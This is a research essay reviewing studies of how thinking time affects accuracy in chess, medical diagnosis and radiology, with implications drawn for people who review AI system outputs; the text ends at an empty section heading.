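In several common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones and gave up a certain win for no apparent benefit. Anderson and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps these positions mislead strong players in particular, because a rule that usually works for them leads to the wrong move.

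With more time on the clock, the blunder rate fell proportionally more for stronger players, whereas in the experiments the weaker players gained most. Both can be true, because a smaller proportional fall can still prevent more blunders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra time reduces a strong player's blunder rate from 4% to 2% and a weak player's from 20% to 14%. The strong player's rate falls by half and the weak player's by only 30%, but the weak player avoids three times as many blunders. The timescales also differ. A master with two seconds for a move may still gain a lot from one more second, even if the same master gains little after the first 15 seconds.

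### Slow moves by professionals

Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on. This held at every level of remaining time and blunder potential, and even among players in exactly the same position.

Sunde and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 215,000 moves by professionals rated at least 2,500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory, and recorded whether each later move was the engine's first choice. They compared each move only with the same player's other moves in the same game, so weak players being slow can't explain the pattern.

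In classical games, players were about two percentage points less likely to play the best move for each extra minute they spent on a move. The drop per minute was much larger in rapid and blitz games, where players have much less time. The last column of the table below is a rough conversion of the published figures. It assumes a 60-move game with the usual time allowance for each format, including the seconds players gain with each move.

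| Format | Total time per player | Change per extra minute | Change per extra 1% of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 120 minutes | −2.3 points | −2.8 points |
| Rapid | 25 minutes | −13.4 points | −3.4 points |
| Blitz | 5 minutes | −66.6 points | −3.3 points |

The decline was nearly linear from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so it wasn't only due to obvious moves that players made instantly. It remained after Sunde and colleagues controlled for the time left on the clock, the number of positions the engine had to examine to reach a fixed search depth, and the gap in value between the best move and the second best. In classical games, these controls reduced the decline from 2.3 points per minute to 1.8.

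In the 2022 version of the paper by Sunde and colleagues, which covered about 80,000 classical moves, players were 0.19 percentage points less likely to play the best move for each extra minute they had left on the clock. With time spent on the move and difficulty held constant, they were 0.06 points more likely to play it. The direction changed partly because players with more time left think longer, by about six seconds for each extra minute, and longer thinking is associated with worse moves.

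Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with plenty of time left may play better because they are under less stress. Differences in how hard the moves were could also explain the result. A player who spends three minutes on a move with an hour left could have kept thinking, so they probably found the move fairly easy, while a player who spends three minutes with only ten left probably found it hard. If so, comparing moves that took the same amount of time means comparing easier moves with harder ones, and players with more time left would seem to play better even if the time left had no effect.

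A suggestive result in the appendix to the 2022 version has the same problem, because the estimate also holds the player's own thinking time constant. For each extra minute the opponent had just spent thinking, a player's reply was about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be the best move. This might be a benefit of assigned time, since players can think during the opponent's turn without using their own clock and don't choose how long that turn lasts.

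### Does long thought make moves worse?

Journalists have drawn opposite advice from chess research. eSchool News' *is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) presented the study by Moxley and colleagues as a sign that people are better off thinking than trusting intuition. Rediff covered the study of professional games under the title *Why Less Thinking Time Can Improve Strategic Decisions* (2026). LMU's press release for that study, *Complex decisions* (2026), quotes Sunde as saying that, when measurable difficulty is constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions".

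That could mean that thinking longer makes the decision worse, or only that long thinking predicts a bad decision. The paper supports the second, weaker reading. It reports an association, points out that nobody randomized the thinking times, and suggests that players think longer about moves that they find harder in ways the measures don't capture. This selection explanation matches the theory of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which people stop early when the evidence happens to be clear.

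The best argument that the damage is real is that the drop barely shrank after the researchers allowed for difficulty. But they mostly measured difficulty for a computer, and the number of steps an engine needs can be a poor guide to how hard a grandmaster finds a position. The drop also remained when they used Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. The version they used imitates players rated 1,900, though, at least 600 points below the professionals in the study, so it may not reflect what professionals find hard.

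The same position can also be harder for some players than for others. Suppose that 100 players reach the same ending. Sixty have studied it, move in two seconds and are right 98% of the time. The other forty have to work it out, take twenty seconds and are right 70% of the time, but would have been right only 50% of the time in two seconds. The slow moves are then much less accurate than the fast ones, even though the extra time made the forty players more accurate. Differences like this could produce the same-position result that Anderson and colleagues report.

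The pattern across formats also fits selection better. If a minute of thought harmed a move, it should do roughly the same harm in any game. But the drop per minute is about thirty times as large in blitz as in classical chess, and similar in all three formats when time is measured as a share of the total. Three seconds in a blitz game goes with about the same drop as 72 seconds in a classical game. It seems unlikely that three seconds of thinking could do that much damage, but a player who stops for an extra three seconds in a blitz game might already be in a difficult position.

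The experiments tested the effect of time most directly, by giving the same people more time on the same positions. On average, the weaker players' moves improved, the masters' moves stayed about equally good, and no group got worse. This is good evidence that thinking for up to five minutes doesn't generally harm a move. It is weaker evidence about a forty-minute think late in a tiring game, where a player might talk themselves out of a good idea.

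The drop with time was steeper in more complex positions, but this is weak evidence that deliberation backfires on hard problems, because the result depends on how moves are scored. In the 2022 version, the effect of complexity reversed when the researchers measured how much worse the chosen move was than the best move, instead of whether it was the best move.

Thinking for a long time about one move can also do harm by leaving less time for later moves. A player might be right to stop after one minute even though a second minute would improve the move. Similarly, a reviewer with fifty answers to check by the end of the day has to decide how much time to give each one.

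### Thinking where it pays

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how to decide whether to keep thinking. It originated in artificial intelligence research, as a way for programs to decide how to use limited computing resources. Under this theory, further thought is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the expected loss from the time or computation it uses. Suppose a minute's thought would raise a chess player's chance of winning from 50% to 53%. If the player has an hour left, using that minute might reduce their later chances by less than one percentage point, so the thought is worthwhile. With ninety seconds left, it might reduce them by twenty points, so the player would do better to move sooner.

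The theory doesn't require people to do this sum in their heads. It predicts only that they will behave roughly as if they had. Russek and colleagues tested the prediction on 12.49 million online games. For each position, they used a chess engine to find the move that looks best at a glance (searching one move deep) and the move that is best after a search fifteen moves deep. They defined the benefit of computation as

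benefit = value of the best move − value of the move that looks best at a glance.

Both values are chances of winning calculated by the deeper search. If the two moves are the same, the benefit is zero, because thinking wouldn't change the decision. In one of the paper's examples, taking a pawn with Black's queen looks good, but the deeper search shows that it leaves Black's king open to a rook sacrifice and then checkmate. Black could prevent this by offering to exchange queens, so the benefit of thinking is large.

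In all eleven time formats, players took longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from zero to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in both. Thinking time rose less steeply at higher benefits. Stronger players' thinking times followed the benefit more closely, which suggests that part of chess skill is knowing when to think. Russek and colleagues call this difference between stronger and weaker players modest, but it was robust.

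This helps explain why professionals' slow moves are worse, since those moves will come mostly from positions where the first idea is likely to be wrong.

Sunde and colleagues found that professionals spend less time when the best move is far better than the second best, even though mistakes do the most damage there. This appears to conflict with the other study. But in many such positions the best move is obvious, such as recapturing a queen, so thinking longer gains the player nothing, however bad the alternatives are. The benefit measure accounts for this because it compares the best move with the one the player would have made anyway. Likewise, high stakes give a reviewer reason to spend longer only if more checking might change the verdict.

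Players can't know how much they will benefit from thinking longer until they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the first-glance value of each move as uncertain and averages over what a deeper search might reveal. This predicted thinking times better than the true benefit did. Players took longer over positions with a high expected benefit even when the true benefit was zero because the obvious move was already right. They couldn't have known that without checking, so the time wasn't necessarily wasted. Similarly, it may be sensible for a reviewer to spend ten minutes confirming an answer that turns out to be correct.

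Russek and colleagues estimated how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning by comparing how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Each extra second lowered that chance more when the player had already spent longer on the move, and also when little time remained. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking longer would show the same broad pattern as the real players, taking more time when the benefit was larger, but with each further increase in benefit adding less time. Real players departed from this ideal by speeding up too little as their time ran down and by moving slowest when they had an intermediate amount left.

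The expected-benefit calculation also assumes that players know how unreliable their first impressions are. They may not know this when a position is misleading, and a player who feels sure that the queen should take the pawn will play the move at once.

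## Medical diagnosis: fast and slow decisions by doctors

Doctors, unlike chess players, often can't see everything that bears on their decision. The decisive fact may be the result of a test nobody has ordered, or something the doctor never learned. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, report that up to one in five diagnoses in emergency medicine may be wrong.

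Researchers often study such errors with written cases, which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis. In one case, a 38-year-old man who has had ulcerative colitis for twelve years comes to hospital with severe, bloody diarrhoea, which began after six days of antibiotics for a respiratory infection. The correct diagnosis is pseudomembranous colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that antibiotics can cause, although ulcerative colitis is the more obvious explanation. A doctor who settles on ulcerative colitis too soon might notice the antibiotics if given more time. But one who doesn't know that antibiotics can have this effect could still be wrong after hours of rereading the case.

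Researchers disagree about which kind of mistake is more common. Many start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). One view is that doctors should slow down because most diagnostic errors come from the shortcuts of System 1. For example, a doctor might stop looking for alternatives once a plausible diagnosis comes to mind (premature closure), or favour a diagnosis because they recently saw a patient who had it (availability bias).

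*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer, 2024) argues instead that errors come from both fast and slow thinking, typically because the doctor can't draw on the right knowledge. Slowing down wouldn't supply that knowledge, so training or a reference book would help more.

### Quick diagnoses are more often right

*The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy* (Sherbino, Dore and colleagues, 2012) found that faster diagnoses tended to be more accurate. The researchers gave 25 written cases to 75 medical graduates who had just taken a Canadian licensing exam. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54, the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the main cause of error.

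The relationship was also negative within 23 of the 25 cases, so it didn't arise only because some cases were easier for everyone. But a case can be easier for one graduate than for another. In 19 of the cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. Someone who has seen several patients with a disease may recognize it at once. The negative relationship held when the researchers controlled for exam scores, but those scores measure general knowledge, and a graduate with a high score may never have seen a particular disease.

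These graduates chose their own times, whereas Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tried to change how long people took. They told 96 residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and told another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69 seconds, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

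Within each group, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones, probably because residents took longer on the cases they found hard and got more of them wrong. The extra time itself doesn't seem to have caused the errors, since the careful group did no worse than the quick group.

The experiment is weaker evidence that extra time doesn't help. Twenty seconds is a small change, and with about 4,000 diagnoses, the comparison could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. The quick group took part in 2010 and the careful group in 2011, so the two groups may also have differed in ability.

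Monteiro and colleagues dealt with the last problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 more experienced emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the instructions again made no significant difference to accuracy. Experience made a large difference. The emergency physicians were right 71% of the time and took 54 seconds per case, while the residents were right 43% of the time and took 65 seconds. *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (Monteiro, 2013) concludes that experience and knowledge predict accuracy better than time or reflection does.

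### Comparing residents with themselves

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave eight cases to 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. They compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's wrong ones, to rule out the possibility that faster doctors were simply better doctors. Adjusted for the length of each case, the average time was 115 seconds for correct diagnoses and 129 seconds for wrong ones.

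Residents were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate than the others, with differences in average confidence accounting for only 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents (R² = 0.03). A resident's confidence might therefore help them decide which cases to recheck, but a hospital couldn't use it to find its most reliable residents.

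The 3% figure probably makes the residents look worse than they were, because eight cases are too few to measure a resident's ability well. If a resident has an even chance of getting each case right, luck alone typically moves their score by about 18 percentage points.

Staal and colleagues doubt that case difficulty fully explains why the wrong diagnoses took longer. They argue that residents judged their own performance too inaccurately to have consistently slowed down on the cases they would get wrong. This argument isn't convincing, because residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said they had put more effort into them. A person can also slow down because a case is confusing without realizing that their eventual answer is wrong.

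The researchers wanted to test whether doctors make errors caused by bias faster than other errors. To induce availability bias, they first showed residents some cases with correct diagnoses, such as pneumonia. The residents then diagnosed new cases that looked similar but had different causes. Residents who had seen the earlier case were not significantly more likely to repeat its diagnosis, so the attempt to induce bias failed.

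In an exploratory analysis, the few errors that repeated an earlier diagnosis (biased errors) took 115 seconds, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents made biased errors, and the difference between biased and other errors wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). If the difference is real, biased errors behave like the misleading items in the drift-diffusion model, and response times can't be used to detect them.

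### When time pressure does lower accuracy

*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) describes three experiments in Riyadh that used a stronger form of pressure. After each case, a screen told some residents that they were falling behind schedule. The message was false. It appeared regardless of how fast they worked, and there was no time limit.

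In the first experiment, with 37 residents, the only feedback was a pair of coloured bars showing the work and time remaining. Residents who saw the bars worked only about 12 seconds faster per case and were as accurate as the others. Diagnoses scored 1 if correct and 0.5 if partly correct. The average score was about 0.8 on straightforward cases and 0.25 on complex ones, with or without time pressure.

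The second experiment, published as *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), added written warnings and asked residents to imagine a busy emergency room. This time, the 23 residents under pressure were both faster and less accurate, taking 96 seconds per case and scoring 0.33, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 for the other 19. In the third experiment, with 75 residents, those under pressure took 86 seconds and scored 0.44, compared with 182 seconds and 0.53 for the rest.

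Mason and colleagues compare studies of time pressure without pooling their results. A rough meta-analysis of the two experiments in which the pressure worked, weighted toward the larger and more precise one, gives an average loss of about 0.11 points per case.

Another experiment used the same eight cases with residents in Saudi Arabia. Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether interrupting residents with puzzles or colleagues' questions made them less accurate, and found no such effect in any of their three experiments. The uninterrupted residents in the first experiment are a useful comparison because they took much longer than ALQahtani's residents. The table puts all the scores on the same scale, where 1 means that every diagnosis was correct.

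| Group diagnosing the same eight cases | Average time per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ALQahtani's third experiment, under pressure | 86 seconds | 0.44 |
| ALQahtani's second experiment, under pressure | 96 seconds | 0.33 |
| ALQahtani's second experiment, no pressure | 152 seconds | 0.51 |
| ALQahtani's third experiment, no pressure | 182 seconds | 0.53 |
| Alajaji and colleagues, no interruptions | 319 seconds | 0.46 |

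The scores fit a curve that rises for the first two or three minutes and then levels off. But they come from different groups of residents, who may have differed in ability, and nobody set the times. Only the comparisons within ALQahtani's experiments were randomized.

### Why the experiments disagree

ALQahtani considers several reasons why pressure lowered accuracy in Riyadh but not in Canada, including that the Canadian pressure was milder. The instructions in Riyadh stressed speed six times and accuracy once, while the quick group in Canada was told twice to be accurate. The pressure also reduced time per case by 37% and 53% in the two later Riyadh experiments, while the quick group in Canada took only 22% less time than the careful group. The milder pressure is probably the simplest explanation. A doctor who has a fifth less time may only skip a final check of an answer they have already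 reached, but one who has half the time may not finish reading the test results.

Alternatively, the Canadian cases may have been too hard for extra time to help. But the Riyadh cases can't have been much easier, because residents without pressure scored only 0.51 and 0.53 there, even with half marks for partly correct answers. ALQahtani found no significant effect of pressure on the four hardest of the eight cases (p = 0.08), but this is weak evidence that the effect disappears when cases are hard, because the result was close to significance and came from only half the cases.

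Experience could matter too. Pressure had no significant effect on the more experienced half of the residents in the second experiment, which fits the Canadian result for emergency physicians. But that analysis included only about 22 people, and the less experienced Canadian doctors didn't do worse under pressure either.

It is also unclear whether the residents in Riyadh lost accuracy because they spent less time or because they felt rushed. In the third experiment, those under pressure reported more stress (5.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.7) and recalled considering fewer plausible alternatives (0.37 per case, compared with 0.51). ALQahtani concludes that pressure harms accuracy both by causing stress and by reducing the number of alternatives considered. But the statistical model behind this conclusion left out accuracy, and in that model stress was not significantly related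 to the number of alternatives.

Imposing a time limit would be a better test of the effect of time. Mason and colleagues describe a study in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations and then had a randomly varied amount of time to fill in a form about the patient. Those with less time performed worse. But a time limit doesn't affect everyone equally. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* points out that a nurse who normally works quickly may hardly notice a fixed deadline. The average effect of a deadline may therefore combine a large loss for slow workers with almost none for fast ones.

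Conversely, doctors can feel short of time without changing what they do. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents' decisions in 55 cases. In the 11 cases where they felt time pressure, they looked for about as many clues as in the others (8.1 compared with 7.9) and were about equally confident. To learn how having less time affects reviewers, a manager would therefore have to measure how long they take as well as how rushed they feel.

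### A procedure for using the time

Structured reflection gives doctors specific steps to follow in the extra time, which simply telling them to be careful does not. Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues have tested it in several trials. The doctor writes down an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses, makes the same lists for each, and ranks them all. For the man with bloody diarrhoea, the doctor would have to consider how the antibiotics fit with each diagnosis.

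Mason and colleagues summarize three of these trials. In the first, 36 residents evaluated six cases and then diagnosed eight more as quickly as possible, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different causes. The second-year residents were misled by the resemblance, but the first-year residents were not. When the residents then followed the reflection procedure on four cases, both groups were right more often than when working quickly (p = 0.006).

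The second trial used a Wikipedia article about a rare disease in place of the earlier cases. Six hours after reading it, the 38 physicians tended to misdiagnose cases that resembled the disease. Their accuracy improved when they went through four of the cases again with the procedure. The p-values printed in the review for these findings, 0.16 and 0.27, would make both non-significant. These p-values may be misprints, since the review treats both findings as real.

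In the third trial, 63 physicians were less accurate when the written case described a patient who behaved in a distressing way. Reflecting on the cases again improved their diagnoses (p = 0.002).

The procedure may have helped where the Canadian instruction to be reflective did not because listing contrary findings directly counters confirmation bias, by making doctors look for evidence they would otherwise ignore. But the trials also made it easier for the procedure to help. In the first trial, the researchers had hurried the residents and planted a wrong idea, so there were obvious errors to correct on a second look. Reflection also came after the quick diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effects of extra time and a second attempt. To isolate the procedure's benefit, a trial would need another group that spent equally long on an unguided second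 look.

Reconsidering a diagnosis without guidance seems to improve accuracy a little. Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2015), in *Blink or think*, examined the keystrokes of 500 residents taking a certification exam with 80 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis. Residents changed their answers to an average of 9.6 questions, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong. The average net gain was at most about three questions, or four percentage points, and would be smaller if some changes were from one wrong answer to another. The residents chose which answers to reconsider, so someone who had to reconsider every answer might gain less per minute.

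Hess and colleagues conclude that further reflection helps most with complex cases, but ALQahtani suggests that extra time may not help with difficult ones. Both could be right if extra time helps most with cases of intermediate difficulty.

Other procedures have had mixed results. Staal and colleagues cite tests that found no improvement in accuracy from a tool for slowing down, general checklists against bias, or training doctors to question their first idea. Mason and colleagues report that medical students did better with a mnemonic that prompted them to ask what else the problem might be and what the evidence was. They also describe a study of 191 physicians who examined a simulated heart patient. Those who then went through a checklist and examined the patient again became more accurate. The second examination meant they could notice a sign they had missed the first time, which reflecting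 on their original notes could not have revealed.

### Checking someone else's diagnosis

People who check AI output start with an answer the system has already proposed. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) studied a similar task in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*. They showed 19 residents 12 written cases, each with a diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague, and asked whether they agreed with it. Half of the suggested diagnoses were wrong. The residents had no time limit, and a camera tracked where they looked.

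Residents gave the correct diagnosis 57% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The study had no group that saw no suggestion, so it cannot show how much of this gap comes from correct suggestions helping residents and how much from wrong ones misleading them.

| Suggested diagnosis | Resident's final diagnosis | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
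| Correct | Correct | 69 seconds | 67% |
| Correct | Wrong | 68 seconds | 64% |
| Wrong | Correct | 86 seconds | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71 seconds | 67% |

The residents who rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right diagnosis took about 15 seconds longer than the others. They also spent longer looking at the details that pointed to the correct diagnosis, 6.3 seconds compared with about 4. Overturning an answer takes more work than agreeing with it, so a supervisor who treated every slow review as a bad sign would be suspicious of the most valuable reviews, the ones that caught errors.

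The extra time may not have caused the corrections. Residents who knew the disease may have noticed a detail that didn't fit and then spent longer on it, while others could have looked at it for just as long without seeing the problem. Staal and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that knowledge of the specific disease protects people from a wrong suggestion. The time difference is also uncertain because it is based on only 22 such corrections.

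Residents who reached a wrong diagnosis after a wrong suggestion took about as long as those who reached a correct diagnosis after a correct suggestion, and they were exactly as confident.

### Rethinking and obtaining new evidence

An evaluator can use extra time to reconsider the facts they have in light of what they already know, or to get new evidence, such as a test result or a passage from a medical journal. Only new evidence can raise the maximum accuracy they can reach, as a dictionary does for someone comparing sentences in Lojban, a language they don't know.

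In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) studied how much new evidence helps. They asked 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses in Australia to answer 16 clinical questions twice. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy.

The participants first answered from their own knowledge, then answered the same questions with a search engine that covered about 733,000 medical articles. Each search had a limit of three, six or nine minutes, with a countdown on the screen. Everyone worked under all three limits, and the researchers rotated them across questions so that the easiest ones didn't all fall under one limit.

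Participants were right 34% of the time before searching and 54% of the time after. The first figure is about what they would have got by guessing, since most questions had three possible answers (yes, no or conflicting evidence). After each search, they rated how much time they had had, and the researchers used these ratings to sort the answers by time pressure.

| Time pressure | What participants said about their time | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
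|---|---|---|---|
| High | Less than enough | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | Just enough | 35% | 55% |
| Low | More than enough | 36% | 65% |

These rows show levels of time pressure, not the three-, six- and nine-minute time limits, so they partly separate easy searches from hard ones. A participant with three minutes who found the answer in one would count as under low pressure, while one still searching after nine minutes would probably count as under high pressure.

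For example, suppose everyone has six minutes per question, and half the answers take two minutes to find while the other half take ten. Participants find the two-minute answers and say they had more than enough time. On the ten-minute questions, they run out of time, guess, and say they had too little. Accuracy would be much higher under low reported pressure than under high, even though everyone had the same limit.

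The similar starting points don't solve this problem, because they show only that participants knew about equally little in advance, not that the answers were equally easy to look up. The researchers assigned the time limits at random, so comparing accuracy under the three limits would give a fair estimate of the effect of extra time. The published comparison uses felt pressure instead, so the 24-point gap between high and low pressure should not be read as the effect of time.

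The 20-point gain from before to after the search is easier to interpret, although some of it could have come from participants rethinking their answers while they searched. No group had the same amount of time without the search engine, which would have tested this. Rethinking probably contributed little, because participants could have spent a few minutes on each question in the first round but took an average of 34 seconds, and their accuracy was close to chance. They seem to have lacked relevant knowledge rather than time. Van der Vegt and colleagues also cite two earlier studies without time pressure, in which searching raised accuracy from 29% to 50% and from 32% to 46%.

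Searching for new evidence may take longer to improve accuracy than rethinking does. A person has to word a query, choose an article and find the relevant passage before learning anything, so accuracy probably stays flat at first and then rises as the search continues. Stopping partway through could even lower accuracy. Participants who felt short of time more often changed a right answer to a wrong one, perhaps because they had read one misleading article and had no time for a second. If so, an employer who gives reviewers a search tool but only two minutes to use it may get little benefit.

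Doctors also obtain new evidence by ordering tests. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023) gave 24 physicians five simulated patients with hormonal disorders. For each patient, the physicians read a history and a physical examination, then chose which of ten sets of results to open, such as blood tests, X-rays and scans. They misdiagnosed 47% of the 111 cases they completed.

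Physicians spent a median of 250 seconds on the test results in the cases they got right, compared with 199 seconds in the cases they got wrong. They spent no longer on the history or the physical examination in the correct cases. With written cases, slower diagnoses are usually worse. The pattern was different here probably because time spent on test results can give physicians facts they lacked. However, the physicians chose how long to spend, and the difference in time was only just statistically significant.

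The physicians did not open significantly more results in the cases they got right, so studying each result properly may have mattered more than collecting many of them. In the case with the most errors, several physicians overlooked a lung mass on a chest X-ray that was essential to the diagnosis. Finding such things in an image is a separate skill. The physicians' confidence did not distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones, with a median of 8 out of 10 for both.

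Frey and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause, using the physicians' written explanations, and the results support neither side of the dispute outright. They attributed 15% of the errors to missing knowledge and 17% to premature closure. In one such case of premature closure, a physician diagnosed migraine without opening any blood tests or scans, but the patient had an adrenal disorder. The most common cause, at 23%, was mistaking one disease for a similar or more common one, which could come from haste or ignorance. The researchers had to choose a single cause for each error, although a doctor who knows little about a disease is also more likely to stop looking for it.

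The difference between rethinking and getting new evidence can be similarly unclear. One of ALQahtani's cases describes a man with weight loss, low blood pressure and darkened skin, and its last line mentions calcium deposits in his adrenal glands. A hurried resident might skip that line and find it on a second reading, which would give them new information as a test would. Once they have taken in every line, rereading can only help them draw better conclusions, and that depends on whether they know the signs of Addison's disease.

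### From written cases to patients

Written cases give every doctor the same patient and have a known answer, so researchers can compare fast and slow decisions fairly. ALQahtani cites research in which written cases detected differences between groups of physicians and compared well with other measures of quality, such as reviews of medical records and visits by actors playing patients.

But in a written case, somebody has already asked the right questions, ordered the tests and left out most of what was irrelevant. Staal and colleagues cite reviews of real patient records in which doctors often gathered too little information or failed to follow up on important findings. Mason and colleagues describe interviews with out-of-hours general practitioners, who spoke of "firefighting": dealing with the immediate problem, collecting no more information and making sure that the patient had a safety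 net. Doctors who run short of time may cut questions and tests before they cut any thinking. An experiment that gives them all the facts would not measure that loss, so the Canadian results probably understate the harm that haste does in a clinic.

A person reading an AI system's answer is in some ways closer to a resident with a written case than to a doctor with a patient, because the system has selected which facts to mention. But the writer of a case makes sure it contains enough information to reach the diagnosis, while an AI system's answer may leave out the one fact that would show it to be wrong.

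Researchers also choose cases that will produce many errors. Frey and colleagues tried out ten cases and kept the five hardest. In many of these experiments, residents and physicians got about half the diagnoses wrong, but ALQahtani cites an estimate that 10% to 15% of diagnoses in clinical specialties are wrong. Where doctors make so few mistakes, extra time can't raise overall accuracy by much.

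A single score for each diagnosis also leaves out what happens afterward. A doctor can start a treatment, see how the patient responds and change course, and some errors matter much less than others. In the study by Frey and colleagues, many of the physicians recognized Cushing's syndrome, a disorder of excess cortisol, but didn't identify the patient's rare form of it. The study counted their diagnoses as wrong, although in practice these physicians would probably have sent the patient to a specialist who could identify the form.

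The time allowances in these experiments can be unrealistic too. According to van der Vegt and colleagues, the average primary care consultation lasts less than five minutes in 18 countries that together contain about half the world's population. A doctor there who used the full six minutes to search the literature would spend longer searching than the average visit lasts.

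## Looking for faults in scans, manuscripts and code

Someone who inspects a scan, a research paper or a program is looking for a fault that may not be there. Checking AI output is often like this, because most answers may be fine and the evaluator has to decide whether to object to any.

An inspector's hit rate is the share of faulty items they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

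Longer inspection can raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because each extra minute gives the reviewer another chance to find the fault and another chance to mistake something harmless for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer rejects an answer as soon as anything in it looks wrong. Each minute, they have a 20% chance of spotting the error in a faulty answer and a 3% chance of objecting to something harmless in a sound one. If the chance per minute is p, the chance that they have rejected the answer after t minutes is 1 − (1 − p)^t.

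| Time per answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct judgments if half the answers are faulty | Correct judgments if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 3% | 59% | 93% |
| 5 minutes | 67% | 14% | 77% | 85% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 26% | 82% | 75% |
| 20 minutes | 99% | 46% | 77% | 57% |

When only 5% of answers are faulty, accuracy falls from the start as review time increases, even though the reviewer catches more errors. In a batch of 1,000 such answers, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each instead of one catches about 35 more errors but also rejects about 220 more sound answers. The extra time is worth spending only if missing an error is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a sound answer, and even then only if the reviewer's time costs little.

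Reviewers could avoid much of the rise in false alarms by using the extra minutes to test each suspicion, for instance by running the code.

### What radiologists see at a glance

Radiologists can spot many abnormalities almost immediately. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* recounts a 1975 experiment in which Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists X-rays for a fifth of a second. The radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 30%, so a glance is much better than guessing but far too inaccurate for a diagnosis. Later experiments found about the same sensitivity for mammograms shown for a quarter or half of a second.

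A glance also guides where experts look next. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, their eyes land on 67% of breast cancers within one second. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes Kundel and Nodine's explanation that the observer may spend about a second taking in the whole image without needing to move their eyes.

The benefit of searching a chest X-ray for longer can end quickly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports a comparison between human observers and a computer that scanned the image at random. After the first ten seconds, the people covered more of the image than the computer, but the extra coverage had no significant effect on how many lung nodules they found.

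A computed tomography (CT) scan consists of many cross-sectional images, so there is much more to search. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read twelve abdominal scans at their normal speed and twelve of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. The experimenters set the speed, so this is fairly good evidence that reading faster causes more major misses. The size of the effect is much less certain, because there were only five radiologists and one of them didn't get worse.

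Haste can also reduce false alarms, as it did in another experiment in which fourteen radiologists read three batches of thirty images at different speeds. Nearly all of them managed to read in half their usual time but said they couldn't have kept up that pace. An hour in a laboratory may therefore understate the effects of a whole working day at that speed.

Hospital records show a weaker relationship between time and accuracy. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined 4,862 CT scans of the colon and found that radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal also detected more polyps. But spending 16% more time, or about five minutes on an average scan, was associated with a detection rate only 1% higher. The share of reported polyps that turned out to be real had no clear relationship with time, so the slower radiologists don't seem to have found more polyps by flagging everything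 doubtful. However, the radiologists chose their own pace, and the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared individual CT scans and found almost no difference in reading time. Scans with reporting errors had taken 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 25.0 for scans without. Only 27 scans had errors and reading times varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several minutes. Difficult scans also take longer and produce more errors, which would hide any harm from reading too fast.

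### Misses of search and misses of recognition

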